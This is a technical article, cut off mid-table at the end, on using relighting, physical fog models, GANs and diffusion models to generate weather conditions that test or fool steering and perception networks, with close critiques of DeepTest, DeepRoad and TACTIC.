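# Relighting and weather editing as adversarial attacks on vision systems

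## How light and weather form an image, and how a model can change them

A computer vision system turns an image into something a machine can act on, such as a label, a steering angle or a map of the road ahead. Relighting and weather editing attack or test such a system by changing the light or weather in an image while leaving the objects in it alone. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) is an early example. It tested DAVE-2, a network design from Nvidia that turns the view from a car's front camera into a steering command. The network correctly steered left on one road image, but on a slightly darker copy it steered right, into the guardrail.

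The network was running on stored images, so no car hit anything. The two images differed only in brightness. They showed the same road and guardrail, and the correct answer was the same for both.

### Why a change of light escapes the usual limit

Researchers call the darker picture an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (2023) divides adversarial examples into perturbation-based ones, which generally keep the change below a numerical limit, and unrestricted ones, which have no such limit and may warp the image or run it through a generative model.

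The limit works like this. The attacker takes an image x and looks for a change δ that makes the model wrong, subject to

‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

where ε is the budget and p picks the ruler. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance (square every change, add them up, take the root). L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, and L0 counts how many values changed at all. Very small budgets can do a lot of harm. Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues (2019), in *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, needed an L2 distance of only 0.82 to push one steering network into any steering class they liked.

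The budget is meant to keep the change too small to see, so the correct answer should stay the same and no human has to check it. Pei and colleagues point out that a larger change alters what the picture visibly shows, so a person must inspect it before anyone can call the model's answer wrong.

Ordinary changes in light can far exceed a common L∞ budget, which lets each pixel change by at most 8 levels on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. A tree's shadow that darkens a patch of asphalt from 150 to 60 changes those pixels by 90 levels, yet drivers see nothing unusual.

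The L2 norm is not a very good measure of image differences, even at small distances. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, reports the argument that the norm is a poor guide to how different two images look, and *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives an example. One edit to a photograph of a tennis ball is nearly invisible and measures 24.3 in L2. Another removes the ball, leaving a strawberry as the obvious subject, but has a smaller L2 distance of 23.2.

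Researchers therefore looked for edits that change an image's pixels a lot but preserve its meaning. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) fooled classifiers at a high rate by changing colour and texture. The edited images looked natural despite being far from the originals in Lp distance. Weather editing mostly falls under two other approaches listed in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022): style transfer, which changes an image's appearance but keeps its content, and search over the latent code, the compressed vector or array from which a generative model produces an image.

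An attack with no Lp limit on its pixel changes needs some other constraint, or any edit would count. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for human evaluation of such images, uses human judgement instead, requiring the result to be imperceptible to people within a stated tolerance Δ. It still allows a limit in a generator's latent space, because that leaves the pixels unrestricted. This definition fits weather a little awkwardly, because anyone can see that a snowy street differs from the sunny original, though they may not notice that the snow is artificial.

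### Shading and fog in two formulas

A pixel records light that struck a surface and bounced into the lens. The simplest useful model assumes a Lambertian surface, meaning a matte one that looks equally bright from every viewing direction. Plaster comes close; a wet road does not. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Relighting Against Face Recognition*, who use the model to attack face recognition, write it as

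I = R ⊙ f(N, L)

Here I is the image, and R is the reflectance, the share of incoming light that the surface reflects in each colour. N is the surface normal, the direction the surface faces at each point. L is the light, f computes shading from the normals and light, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication.

With a single distant lamp, shading is the cosine of the angle between the surface normal and the direction of the lamp. A wall of reflectance 0.6 that directly faces the lamp has a brightness of 0.6. At 60 degrees its brightness drops to 0.3, and beyond 90 degrees it is black.

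Outdoors, light arrives from the whole sky, so L has to describe brightness in every direction. The usual method is spherical harmonics, a set of smooth patterns on a sphere that add up to a lighting pattern much as sine waves add up to a sound. One pattern is uniform light, three are gradients, one along each axis (brighter from above than from below, for instance), and five add the next level of detail. L is the list of nine coefficients that set the strengths of these patterns.

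Nine numbers are enough to describe a real sky's light on matte surfaces because each point collects light from an entire hemisphere, which averages out the fine detail. The model omits any effect that depends on more than the direction a surface faces. It produces no mirror-like highlights, and it produces no cast shadows because f has no input for objects that block the light, such as a truck between the sun and the road.

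The formula also gives a way to relight a photograph without knowing R. Divide the new image by the old one and the reflectance cancels:

new I = old I × f(N, new L) / f(N, old L)

If a pixel's value is 120 and its shading falls from 0.8 to 0.4, its new value is 60. But the normals and the old light are estimated from a single picture, and where the old shading is close to zero, dividing by it magnifies any errors in those estimates.

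Fog needs a different formula, because fog sits between the surface and the camera:

I = Jt + A(1 − t)

J is the colour the camera would record in clear air, A is the airlight (the colour of the fog itself), and t is the transmission, the share of the object's light that gets through. In even fog, t = e^(−βd), where d is the distance in metres and β is the density of the fog.

For example, suppose a dark car (J = 0.2) stands on a lighter road (J = 0.4) in fog with β = 0.03 (a visibility of about 100 metres) and an airlight of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. At 20 metres t is 0.55, so the car has a brightness of 0.47 in the image and the road beside it 0.58. At 80 metres t is 0.09, and the values are 0.75 and 0.76. The original gap of 0.2 has shrunk to less than 0.02, which is under five levels on the 0-to-255 scale, so a detector has little contrast for finding the car.

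Since t depends on distance, an accurate fog edit needs the depth of every pixel. A filter that adds the same grey haze to the whole picture uses a single t, which would be correct only if the tree, the car and the horizon were all equally far away.

Both formulas are appealing because their controls have a physical meaning. A tester can convert fog density into metres of visibility and look up how often fog that thick occurs. But the formulas are limited. Snow settles on branches, fills wheel tracks and hides lane markings, and no one-line formula can describe all of these effects.

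### Generators that learn weather from pictures

Learned generators can make a much wider range of changes. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator network produces images and a discriminator network learns to tell them from real ones. Training adjusts the generator to produce images that the discriminator mistakes for real, and over many rounds its output comes to resemble real images.

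Changing the weather in an image, such as turning a sunny road into a snowy one, is an image translation task. Nobody has a large collection of identical frames in both conditions, with the same cars in the same places, so the model has to train on unpaired images, using unrelated sets of sunny and snowy scenes. *DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) made driving scenes with a translation model called UNIT, which has an encoder and a generator for each domain and assumes that matching sunny and snowy images share one latent code. To translate a sunny image into a snowy one, UNIT encodes it with the sunny encoder and decodes the result with the snowy generator.

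The model is trained with three losses. The first penalizes changes to an image that is encoded and decoded within its own domain. The second penalizes generated images that the discriminator for their domain can tell from real ones. The third, cycle consistency, penalizes differences between an original image and the version translated from sun to snow and back. None of these losses includes any physics or requires lane markings to stay in place, though they make it likely that the markings will.

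Later translation models split the latent code into a content code for the layout and a style code for appearance, such as weather or time of day. Swapping the style code while keeping the content code produces the same street at dusk or in rain. This helps testers because the style code can be a short vector, which is easy to search. However, the split is learned and imperfect, so changing the style can also change the content. If most of the snowy training footage came from forest roads, a snowy style may well add trees.

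Diffusion models take another route. During training, noise gradually buries an image and a network learns to predict the noise, so that it can take it out again. A latent diffusion model does this on a compressed version of the image instead of the pixels. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, who search such a model for misleading road surfaces, use the standard recipe, which in slightly simplified notation is

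zₜ = √aₜ · z₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · noise

z₀ is the latent code of the clean image, and aₜ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the steps go by. At aₜ = 0.81 the mixture is 0.9 parts image to 0.44 parts noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, usually with a text prompt to steer the result.

Without further constraints, a generator produces an arbitrary street scene. Inversion makes it possible to edit a particular photograph by finding the latent code or starting noise from which the generator would reproduce it. Running a deterministic sampler's steps backwards can recover this noise almost exactly. A related method needs less computation. It encodes the photograph, adds only part of the noise and then denoises, which preserves much of the original. Adding more noise allows larger changes to the weather but also lets buildings change shape.

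ControlNet also helps preserve the layout. It is an extra branch that takes a spatial guide, such as a lane map, and adds features computed from it to the denoising network at each step, so that the output follows the guide. The model can still redraw anything the guide leaves out, such as a pedestrian when the guide is a lane map.

### Searching for the worst condition

Underneath these different tools the procedure is much the same. There is a set of controls θ, which might be nine light coefficients, a fog density, a style code or an offset to a latent code. A generator G renders the image x under those controls. The target system f processes the result, and a loss measures how far its output falls from the correct answer y. The search then looks for

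the θ, within an allowed range, that makes loss(f(G(x, θ)), y) largest

and the setting it ends on is the optimized condition.

If every component is differentiable, the search can follow the gradient. Ordinary training holds the image fixed and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error, whereas Pei and colleagues hold the weights fixed and adjust the input to increase their objective. When a generator makes the image, the gradient passes back through the target model and the generator to the controls. The search then moves each control a small step in the harmful direction and resets any value outside the allowed range to the nearest limit.

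This is a white-box attack, since it uses the target's internals. Wang and colleagues defend assuming this access partly by arguing that developers increasingly build driving systems on published architectures and checkpoints, and that a company's own red team has the internals anyway. A transfer attack requires less access, because the attacker makes the images against one model and tries them on another whose weights stay hidden.

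Evolutionary search uses only the target's output, without gradients. It starts with a batch of random settings, runs the target on each, keeps the ones that did the most harm, then mixes and mutates them and repeats. It is practical when θ is a short style code, but has little or no chance of working when θ is a full diffusion latent with tens of thousands of numbers.

The allowed range matters more than it seems to, because nothing in the loss favours weather. If the range is wide enough, a gradient search will settle on a faint, meaningless texture when that raises the loss faster than a shadow does, and the "weather attack" becomes an indirect version of the older pixel attack.

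A lighting or weather condition that makes a vision system fail is useful to an attacker only if the attacker can create it at the right place and time. An attacker can create some conditions with a lamp, a projector or paint on the asphalt, but cannot produce fog on demand. A tester only has to show that the condition could occur, because it will eventually occur naturally.

*Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July 2 letter to Tesla from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes glare, fog and airborne dust as "relatively common" in driving. NHTSA is investigating how Tesla's camera-only driver-assistance system, FSD, performs in poor visibility. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, one of them fatal, and raises the concern that the system fails to detect that glare or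 something in the air has degraded its view, or fails to warn the driver in time. The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). It is still open, and NHTSA has not concluded that there is a defect.

The letter counts visibility as reduced only if the vehicle cannot correct the problem itself, and a footnote mentions wipers, headlights and exposure compensation as ways to correct it. Testers should take this into account, because darkening a stored image skips these corrections. In the guardrail case, a real camera might have lengthened its exposure and given the network an image much like the first one.

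### Validity, realism and physical plausibility

An edited image can fail on validity, realism or physical plausibility. It is valid if the correct answer is the same as for the original. It is realistic if it looks like a photograph to a person or an automatic judge, which several groups have tried to measure. It is physically plausible if real light and weather could have produced it from the same scene.

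It is easy to find image edits that preserve the correct answer but look unrealistic. In *DeepTest* (2017), Tian, Jana and colleagues applied simple rain, fog and blur effects to road images and reported thousands of errors in three steering networks. The added rain doesn't change how the road bends, so the correct steering angle stays the same. But in the *DeepRoad* paper, Zhang and colleagues object that the rain is just a set of lines drawn over the picture, and that the fog looks like a dimmed image with smoke mixed in. *Natural & Adversarial Bokeh Rendering via Circle-of-Confusion Predictive Network* (2021) makes a similar criticism of colour attacks, citing yellow rivers and purple trees.

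Thick fog is the reverse case. A correctly rendered image of a pedestrian 150 metres away in thick fog can be realistic and physically plausible even though the pedestrian is no longer visible. A person looking at the same image would miss the pedestrian too, so it is not a valid test of a detector, although driving in such fog would still be dangerous.

The hardest edits to catch are those that look realistic but are physically implausible, such as a shadow that falls towards the sun. On a car with several cameras, the method of Wang and colleagues does not force a shadow in the front view to line up with the neighbouring view, so each image may pass for a photograph even though no single arrangement of sun and objects could produce the whole set.

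### What to compare a result with

Suppose a paper reports that a driving network fails on 40% of images under optimized snow. Interpreting that number requires the three comparisons shown below. All the figures are invented.

| Input to the network | Failures | What the rise from the row above suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Original image (clean score) | 5% | |
| Image passed through the generator, no intended change (reconstruction baseline) | 20% | Harm from the generator itself |
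| Snow with random settings (random baseline) | 28% | Harm from snow in general |
| Snow with searched settings (optimized condition) | 40% | Harm that the search adds |

The clean score separates the network's ordinary mistakes from those the attack causes. The reconstruction baseline shows that snow does not account for all 35 extra points, since 15 of them appear with no snow in the picture. *DeepRoad* describes this problem in *DeepTest*, where the images can look so artificial that it is hard to know whether the network or the test is at fault. The random baseline shows whether the search found anything special or whether any snow would have worked as well. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) acknowledges that attacks with no norm threshold are hard to compare fairly, which makes these internal comparisons more important.

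The subtraction is less exact than it looks in the table, because generator damage may not stay constant and probably grows as the edit gets stronger. In a model like UNIT, the sunny generator produces the plain reconstruction and the snowy generator produces the snow, so a good reconstruction score is no evidence about the snowy generator. Real snowy photographs are a better check when they are available.

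The random baseline must also get as many tries as the search did. Suppose a random setting breaks the system on a given image 2% of the time. Then 200 independent random draws would include at least one failure about 98% of the time. A search that tries 200 settings and reports the worst would therefore look much more effective than a single random draw, even if it were no better than random sampling.

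## DeepRoad: GAN-made snow and rain as a test for steering networks

For DeepTest, Tian and colleagues made fog and rain by layering Adobe Photoshop filters. They ran the edited frames through three steering networks from a public self-driving challenge run by the online school Udacity, and counted 4,448 errors in fog and 741 in rain. They conceded that real weather might never exactly match their images, because its appearance depends heavily on the sun's position and the size of the raindrops.

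DeepRoad started from the objection that failures on such artificial images prove little. Zhang and colleagues argue that the filters look unrealistic, that the fog ignores distance, and that the rain leaves out how real rain wets the lens or windscreen and blurs the view. Snow is even harder to imitate because it changes the road and the trees beside it differently.

DeepTest's retraining experiment has the same weakness. Tian and colleagues retrained one network on some of the filtered images, and its mean squared error on the foggy images left out of retraining fell from 0.18 to 0.10. But the same Photoshop filters produced both sets of images, so the network may only have learned to handle those filters' effects.

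Zhang and colleagues instead wanted a model to learn how weather looks from real footage. They describe their approach as the first use of a GAN for metamorphic testing.

### Testing without an answer key

A tester normally needs to know the right output, but nobody knows it for a newly generated snowy image because no driver ever steered through that scene. Metamorphic testing instead checks how two outputs relate to each other. For example, a tester who doesn't know sin(0.7) can still tell that a program has a bug if its answer for sin(−0.7) isn't the negative of its answer for sin(0.7).

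The rule is called a metamorphic relation, and Zhang and colleagues use this one for steering:

DNN(t(i)) = DNN(i)

Here i is a sunny frame, t is the edit that changes its weather, and DNN(i) is the steering angle the network predicts. The road bends the same way in snow, so the predicted angle should stay the same.

Taken literally, the relation would count a change from 2.0 to 2.1 degrees as a failure. Zhang and colleagues therefore count a frame as inconsistent only if

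|DNN(i) − DNN(t(i))| > ε

with an error bound ε of 10, 20, 30 or 40 degrees. Suppose a network steers 4 degrees right on a sunny frame and 9 degrees left on its snowy version. The gap is 13 degrees, so the frame counts as inconsistent at the 10-degree bound but not at the 20-degree bound.

DeepTest (Tian and colleagues) instead compares the prediction on the edited image with the angle a human driver chose, and allows a squared error of up to λ times the network's mean squared error on unedited images. It lists that mean squared error as 0.06 for a network called Chauffeur, on a scale where 1 stands for 25 degrees. With λ = 5, the largest permitted error is √0.3, or about 14 degrees. However, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) lists nearly the same number, 0.058, as Chauffeur's reported *root* mean squared error.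 If DeepTest's 0.06 is also a root, the correct bound would be only about 3 degrees. It is unclear which bound was used for DeepTest's error counts.

DeepRoad's test needs no human driver because it compares the network's steering only with its own steering in different weather. This makes the test easy to run, but a network passes if it is equally wrong in sun and snow, and fails if it steers badly in the sunny frame but correctly in the snowy one.

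### How UNIT turns a sunny frame into a snowy one

DeepRoad's images come from UNIT, the translation model that Liu, Breuel and Kautz built at Nvidia and described in *Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation Networks* (2017). UNIT has to learn from unpaired images, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is an ill-posed problem. Even if the model knows what sunny and snowy roads look like in general, there are infinitely many ways to match sunny pictures with snowy ones.

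UNIT narrows this down by assuming that a scene has the same latent code in sun and snow. Liu and colleagues describe the code as a compact account of the scene, such as "car in front, trees in back". The sunny and snowy encoders (E) share the weights of their last layer, which encourages them to encode scenes in the same way. The two generators (G) share their first layer but not their later ones, so one can render a tree green and the other can render it white. The snowy version of a sunny frame x is G_snow(E_sun(x)).

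The reconstruction loss adds up the absolute pixel differences between x and G_sun(E_sun(x)). During training UNIT also adds random noise to the code, so the generator has to produce a similar picture from any nearby code. The GAN loss covers the contest with the discriminators, and the cycle-consistency loss compares x with the result of the round trip,

G_sun(E_snow(G_snow(E_sun(x))))

Liu and colleagues warn that sharing weights does not guarantee a match, because the same code could decode into two unrelated images. They rely on the other losses to prevent this. But a model could shift every kerb half a metre to the left when it adds snow and shift it back when it removes the snow. The GAN loss and the cycle loss would not necessarily correct this, because the snowy images could still look convincing and the round trips could still be accurate.

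Nobody knows how often UNIT makes such mistakes with weather, because there are no matching snowy photographs to compare its output with. But Liu and colleagues measured its accuracy on a task with known answers, turning satellite photographs into street maps. The full model got 60% of pixels within 16 levels of the true colour. Removing either the shared weights or the cycle loss lowered this to about 57%.

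UNIT also produces only one style of snow for each frame, so a tester cannot increase the amount of snow. According to the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), UNIT's successor, MUNIT, removed this limit by using separate codes for content and style, and later weather tests search over the style codes.

### One snowy morning and an hour of rain

Zhang and colleagues took their sunny frames from two episodes of highway driving in Udacity's data, which had 15,212 and 5,614 frames. They took 1,000 frames of heavy snow and 1,000 of hard rain from YouTube. To get more variety, they used only videos longer than 20 minutes and skipped near-duplicate frames. They also removed rainy frames that showed wipers by hand. They cropped and resized every image to 240 × 320 pixels.

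DeepRoad's reference list includes only one video each for snow and rain. The snow video shows a drive in Greenville, North Carolina, one morning in January 2018, and the rain video is an hour-long recording of rain on a car roof. By comparison, Liu and colleagues trained UNIT on 6,044 snowy and 28,915 rainy street images from several days and cities. DeepRoad's generator may therefore have learned the look of one road and one camera along with the snow.

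The three networks also came from the Udacity challenge. Autumn computes optical flow, the apparent motion between frames, and feeds it to a convolutional network. Chauffeur extracts features from each frame and uses those from the last 100 frames to predict the steering angle. The design of the third network, Rwightman, is not public, but the test requires only its outputs.

The counts of inconsistent frames were as follows.

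| Weather | Network | Over 10° | Over 20° | Over 30° | Over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues give no failure rates. If each count covers all 20,826 sunny frames, Autumn was inconsistent on 56% of them in snow and 25% in rain, compared with about 2% and 3% for Rwightman.

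Autumn's rain row is odd because the count is the same at every bound, which means rain changed each prediction by either less than 10 degrees or more than 40. On sunny frames, Autumn's average error is under one degree, according to figures from Ul Haq and colleagues. If rain were only making the road harder to read, one would expect at least some errors between 10 and 40 degrees.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn does badly because it has no memory of earlier frames. Another possible cause is that UNIT translates each frame separately, so the texture of the road and the rain may jump from one frame to the next. Autumn's optical flow would register those jumps as motion, and its errors would then come from the generator rather than the rain.

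Some indirect evidence for this comes from Ul Haq and colleagues, who matched 92 sunny sequences from a driving simulator with stretches of real Udacity footage. Autumn's average error on the simulated and real versions differed by less than 2.5 degrees in 95.6% of the pairs, so it handles artificial pictures as long as the video is steady. For Chauffeur the figure was only 66.3%, and in all the other pairs its error was larger on the simulated version. They suggest that Chauffeur may have overfitted to the texture of real photographs. If so, some of its 4,839 inconsistencies in snow could be due to artificial texture and would have appeared in artificial sunshine too.

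Zhang and colleagues report no reconstruction baseline, which would help to settle both cases. It would have taken very little extra work, because UNIT already learns to reconstruct sunny frames during training. If Autumn also failed on sunny frames that UNIT had reconstructed without changing the weather, rain could not be the main cause. Translating frames to rain and back to sunshine would be a useful second check, because it would also use the rainy generator.

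Rwightman was the most consistent of the three, although the other two had ranked above it in the challenge. Zhang and colleagues conclude that DeepRoad can measure how robust different systems are. I think that goes too far, because a network that predicted "straight ahead" for every image would have no inconsistencies. A consistency score is meaningful only alongside the network's accuracy on ordinary frames.

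### Refusing unfamiliar images

The version of the paper that Zhang and colleagues presented at a software-engineering conference in September 2018 reports the same counts and adds a second tool, for input validation, meant to run in the car. If a camera image differs too much from the network's training images, the system does not steer and the driver takes over. "Valid" here means similar to the training data, so a clear photograph of a snowy road can be invalid.

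The check compares images using features from VGGNet, a widely used image-recognition network. One layer supplies the content features, F. Another supplies the style features, for which the check computes a Gram matrix, F·Fᵀ. This matrix records how strongly each pair of features occurs together across the image, so it captures texture but not position. Principal component analysis then reduces the content and style information to three numbers, which makes each image a point in three-dimensional space. The check measures the distance from a new image to the training images, averages the 100 shortest distances and rejects the image if the average exceeds a threshold.

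Zhang and colleagues tried this with 600 images of each kind of weather. At a threshold of 2.5, the system rejected 100% of the rainy images, 85% of the snowy ones and 21% of the sunny ones. Rejecting that many sunny images would be a serious nuisance in a car. The Udacity camera recorded 20 frames a second, so the system would reject about four frames a second on average in fine weather.

The check may also have been responding partly to differences between cameras, because the sunny test images came from Udacity, as the training images did, while all the rainy and snowy ones came from YouTube. Sunny driving videos from YouTube would have made a good control.

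Zhang and colleagues used only real photographs in this experiment to be sure that the inputs were authentic, so they never ran the check on DeepRoad's own snow. Doing so would have given at least a rough measure of how close UNIT's snowy frames are to real ones.

### What the error bound can excuse

DeepRoad generates one snowy and one rainy version of each sunny frame, without searching for weather that makes the steering network fail. As an attack, this is closer to a random baseline than to an optimized condition. One advantage is that DeepRoad cannot home in on the generator's worst mistakes, as a search can.

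Zhang and colleagues' only evidence for realism in 2018 was a handful of pictures. They print translated frames next to frames from YouTube and say that readers can hardly tell their images from genuine ones. They are more guarded in the conference version, where they acknowledge that there is no good standard for realism. They reject the Inception Score, a common automatic measure, because other researchers had found it misleading for comparing GANs. They also acknowledge that trees or cars may disappear in translation, which would threaten the metamorphic relation. Later researchers have asked people to judge generated driving tests, and much of the image generation is now done with diffusion models.

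A more basic objection to the relation is that safe steering on snow may differ from safe steering on a dry road. A driver may follow the wheel tracks of earlier cars instead of the centre of the lane, or take a bend more gently. If drifts have covered the lane markings, there may be no single correct angle.

The error bound addresses this objection fairly well. Ul Haq and colleagues report that in the shorter Udacity episode, steering angles above 3 degrees already indicate a real curve. Following wheel tracks on such a road should change the angle by a few degrees at most, well inside even the strictest bound. Chauffeur's prediction changed by more than 40 degrees on 653 snowy frames, which careful highway driving can't explain.

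(One caution about the degrees themselves is that Udacity's files don't seem to state a unit for steering. Ul Haq and colleagues follow DeepTest in reading 1 as 25 degrees, and could find no other documentation.)

The bound is much less useful for addressing the concern that the GAN has altered the road, because it accounts for the size of a disagreement but not its cause. Suppose UNIT redraws a straight road as a sharp bend. A network that follows the bend is steering correctly for the picture it received, yet its output may still count as inconsistent with a bound of 40 degrees. Raising the bound removes only the mild distortions from the count, so someone has to inspect the images to find the severe ones. Tian and colleagues checked DeepTest's 6,339 reported errors by hand and judged 130 of them to be safe steering. Zhang and colleagues report no similar inspection for DeepRoad.

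A generous bound also hides errors that matter. With a bound of 10 degrees, a network could still pass if it drove straight through a snowy 5-degree curve that it had followed in sunshine. Ul Haq and colleagues tested Autumn, Chauffeur and a third Udacity network on stored images and in a simulator where each steering command affected the next view. Many of the cars left their lane in the simulator even though the networks had made no large errors on the stored images, because small errors added up over time. Large errors on the stored images always coincided with severe safety violations in the simulator. So if UNIT's snow is faithful, Chauffeur's 653 frames point to a real danger, but Rwightman's low counts are no evidence that it could stay on a snowy road.

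## Searching a translation model for the worst weather: TACTIC and model-based training

DeepRoad made only one snowy version of each frame, so a tester could not use it to find which kind of snow would affect a steering network most. *Testing DNN-based Autonomous Driving Systems under Critical Environmental Conditions* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2021) introduced TACTIC, a tool that searches for the kind of rain, snow, night or sunshine that changes a network's steering most, while the road in the picture should stay the same.

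TACTIC searches the style codes of MUNIT, the successor to DeepRoad's UNIT.

### How MUNIT separates the weather from the road

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation*, assume that sunny and rainy images share one space of content codes but have separate spaces of style codes. A rainy style should include the amount of rain, the light and the clouds.

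To make a sunny frame rainy, MUNIT extracts its content code c, draws a rainy style code s from a standard normal distribution, and decodes the two together:

rainy image = G_rain(c, s)

Using one s for many frames gives them all the same rain.

The design of the network helps to keep the layout out of the style code. The style encoder averages its features over the whole image, which discards most of the information about where things are. In the decoder, the style code sets two numbers, γ and β, for each channel of features:

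new z = γ · (z − μ)/σ + β

Here z is a feature value, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its channel. Since γ and β are the same at every position, a style code can't simply put a snowdrift beside the left kerb, but it can change whatever a channel already detects. If one channel responds to lane markings, for example, the style may fade them.

Training combines a GAN loss with several reconstruction losses. One of these encodes each generated image again and penalizes any difference from the content and style codes used to generate it. This discourages the decoder from ignoring the style code, because the code could not then be recovered from the image. Huang and colleagues dropped UNIT's strict requirement that an image translated to the other domain and back match the original, after proving that it would allow only one output per image. As with UNIT, no loss requires lanes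 to stay in place during translation.

### One step of the search

TACTIC applies each candidate style code to all 5,614 frames of the shorter Udacity episode. It therefore looks for weather that is bad for the whole drive, which makes it harder for the search to exploit a glitch in a single frame. The score of a style code s is

F(s) = C(s) + D(s)/(D(s) + 1)

D is the average change in steering angle between the original frames and the translated ones. The fraction maps D to a range of 0 to 1. C measures how much new activity the translated frames cause inside the steering network. Li and colleagues added C so that the search would not keep finding the same type of error.

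In the version of TACTIC with the most detailed results, Li and colleagues record each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training images. This leaves two untouched regions per neuron, one below that range and one above. C is the share of the still-untouched regions that the new frames reach.

This term rewards unusual activity in the network even when the steering is correct, and it favours images that differ from the training data. Unfamiliar weather can produce such activity, but so can a smear left by the generator.

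The search is a (1+1) evolution strategy, one of the simplest evolutionary methods. It mutates one parent to make one child, then keeps whichever scores higher. Here is an invented example with a style code of only two numbers.

Suppose the current rain is (0.4, −1.1) and 1,000 neuron regions are still untouched. This rain changes the steering by 4 degrees on average and reaches 20 of those regions, so its score is 4/(4 + 1) + 20/1,000 = 0.82. The search adds a small random step to get a child, (0.7, −1.3), which changes the steering by 5.5 degrees and reaches 30 regions. The child scores 0.88, so it becomes the new parent. The next child changes the steering by 6 degrees but reaches only 5 regions. The search discards it because it scores only 0.86, even though it changes the steering more.

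The fraction also flattens quickly if D is in degrees. A rise from 1 to 3 degrees adds 0.25 to the score, but a rise from 9 to 19 adds only 0.05, so the coverage term can matter more than the steering term late in a search.

A search stops after 100 steps in a row without improvement. TACTIC then starts a new search from another random code, and repeats this until it has four conditions for each type of weather. Each condition took about 15 hours to find.

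### Searched weather against random weather

Li and colleagues tried TACTIC on three steering networks with five types of weather and light. They report the fullest results for Dave-orig, an open-source network based on Nvidia's design, and say the other two gave consistent results. The counts below are averages over ten runs, out of 22,456 translated frames (5,614 for each of four conditions). They use two of the error bounds from Zhang and colleagues.

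| Weather | Over 10°: random styles | Over 10°: random search | Over 10°: TACTIC | Over 40°: random styles | Over 40°: random search | Over 40°: TACTIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunshine | 1,301 | 1,451 | 2,630 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rain | 1,485 | 3,634 | 9,795 | 0 | 0 | 688 |
| Snow by day | 3,605 | 9,730 | 13,451 | 1 | 14 | 210 |
| Night | 2,971 | 15,833 | 18,675 | 2 | 9 | 4,304 |
| Snow at night | 7,323 | 19,342 | 20,879 | 73 | 4,967 | 12,075 |

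The "random styles" columns use four codes drawn without any selection. TACTIC looks very strong against that baseline, producing more than six times as many errors in rain at the 10-degree bound.

Random search is a fairer comparison because it also tries many codes and keeps the best by the same score. At night it finds 85% as many errors over 10 degrees as TACTIC does, so trying many codes without evolution is enough to get most of that result. Evolution makes a much bigger difference to severe errors. At night, random search finds 9 errors over 40 degrees, while TACTIC finds 4,304.

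Even this comparison may favour evolution somewhat, because both methods presumably stop after 100 failures in a row, and a method that improves in many small steps will run longer.

The sunshine row works as a rough reconstruction baseline, because the original frames are already sunny and translating them into sunshine changes the weather very little. Random sunshine causes 1,301 errors over 10 degrees, and random rain causes 1,485. Over 20 degrees, sunshine causes more errors than rain, 104 against 45. So passing the frames through MUNIT may cause most of the errors seen with random rain.

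Rainy images found by the search cause nearly four times as many errors as sunny images found the same way. This doesn't prove that rain is responsible, because the search may have found a flaw in the rainy generator that the sunny one lacks.

TACTIC also did better than DeepRoad's method when Li and colleagues trained UNIT on the same footage. On 5,614 frames of daytime snow, UNIT's single style caused 1,250 errors over 10 degrees, while each TACTIC condition caused an average of 3,708.

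To check realism, Li and colleagues showed 80 pairs of real and generated images to 34 people (22 students and 12 industry workers). Participants could not tell which image was more realistic in 44% of cases for TACTIC and 41% for DeepRoad. When the generated image came from DeepTest's filters, they chose the real photograph 94% of the time.

The searched weather looks about as good as DeepRoad's unsearched weather, but the evidence is thin because only 20 of the images came from TACTIC. People were also asked to name the weather in each generated image. They were not asked whether the road still bent the same way as in the original, which the steering test depends on.

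### Training on the worst weather

Li and colleagues left retraining on TACTIC's images for future work. A year earlier, Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, had used MUNIT in this way to train image classifiers. Their objective is

min over w of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in Δ of loss(G(x, δ), y; w) ]

Here w is the classifier's weights, x is an image, y is its correct label, G is the translation model, and δ is the model's style code, chosen from an allowed range Δ. The inner part finds the weather in which the current classifier performs worst, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the error in that weather. If G(x, δ) is x + δ with a small norm limit on δ, this becomes ordinary adversarial training against pixel noise.

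Nobody can solve the inner part exactly, so Robey and colleagues tried three approximations. MRT draws several random style codes for each image in a batch and trains on the draw with the highest total loss over the batch, so it doesn't find the worst weather for each image. MAT follows the gradient back through the generator, as Wang and colleagues later did with a diffusion model. MDA trains on all its random draws without looking for the worst case.

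The next table gives the percentage of images that each classifier labelled correctly in the new condition. "Ordinary" training used labelled images from the original condition only. The other three methods could also use a translation model trained on unlabelled images of both conditions.

| Test images | Ordinary | MDA (random) | MRT (worst of random) | MAT (gradient) |
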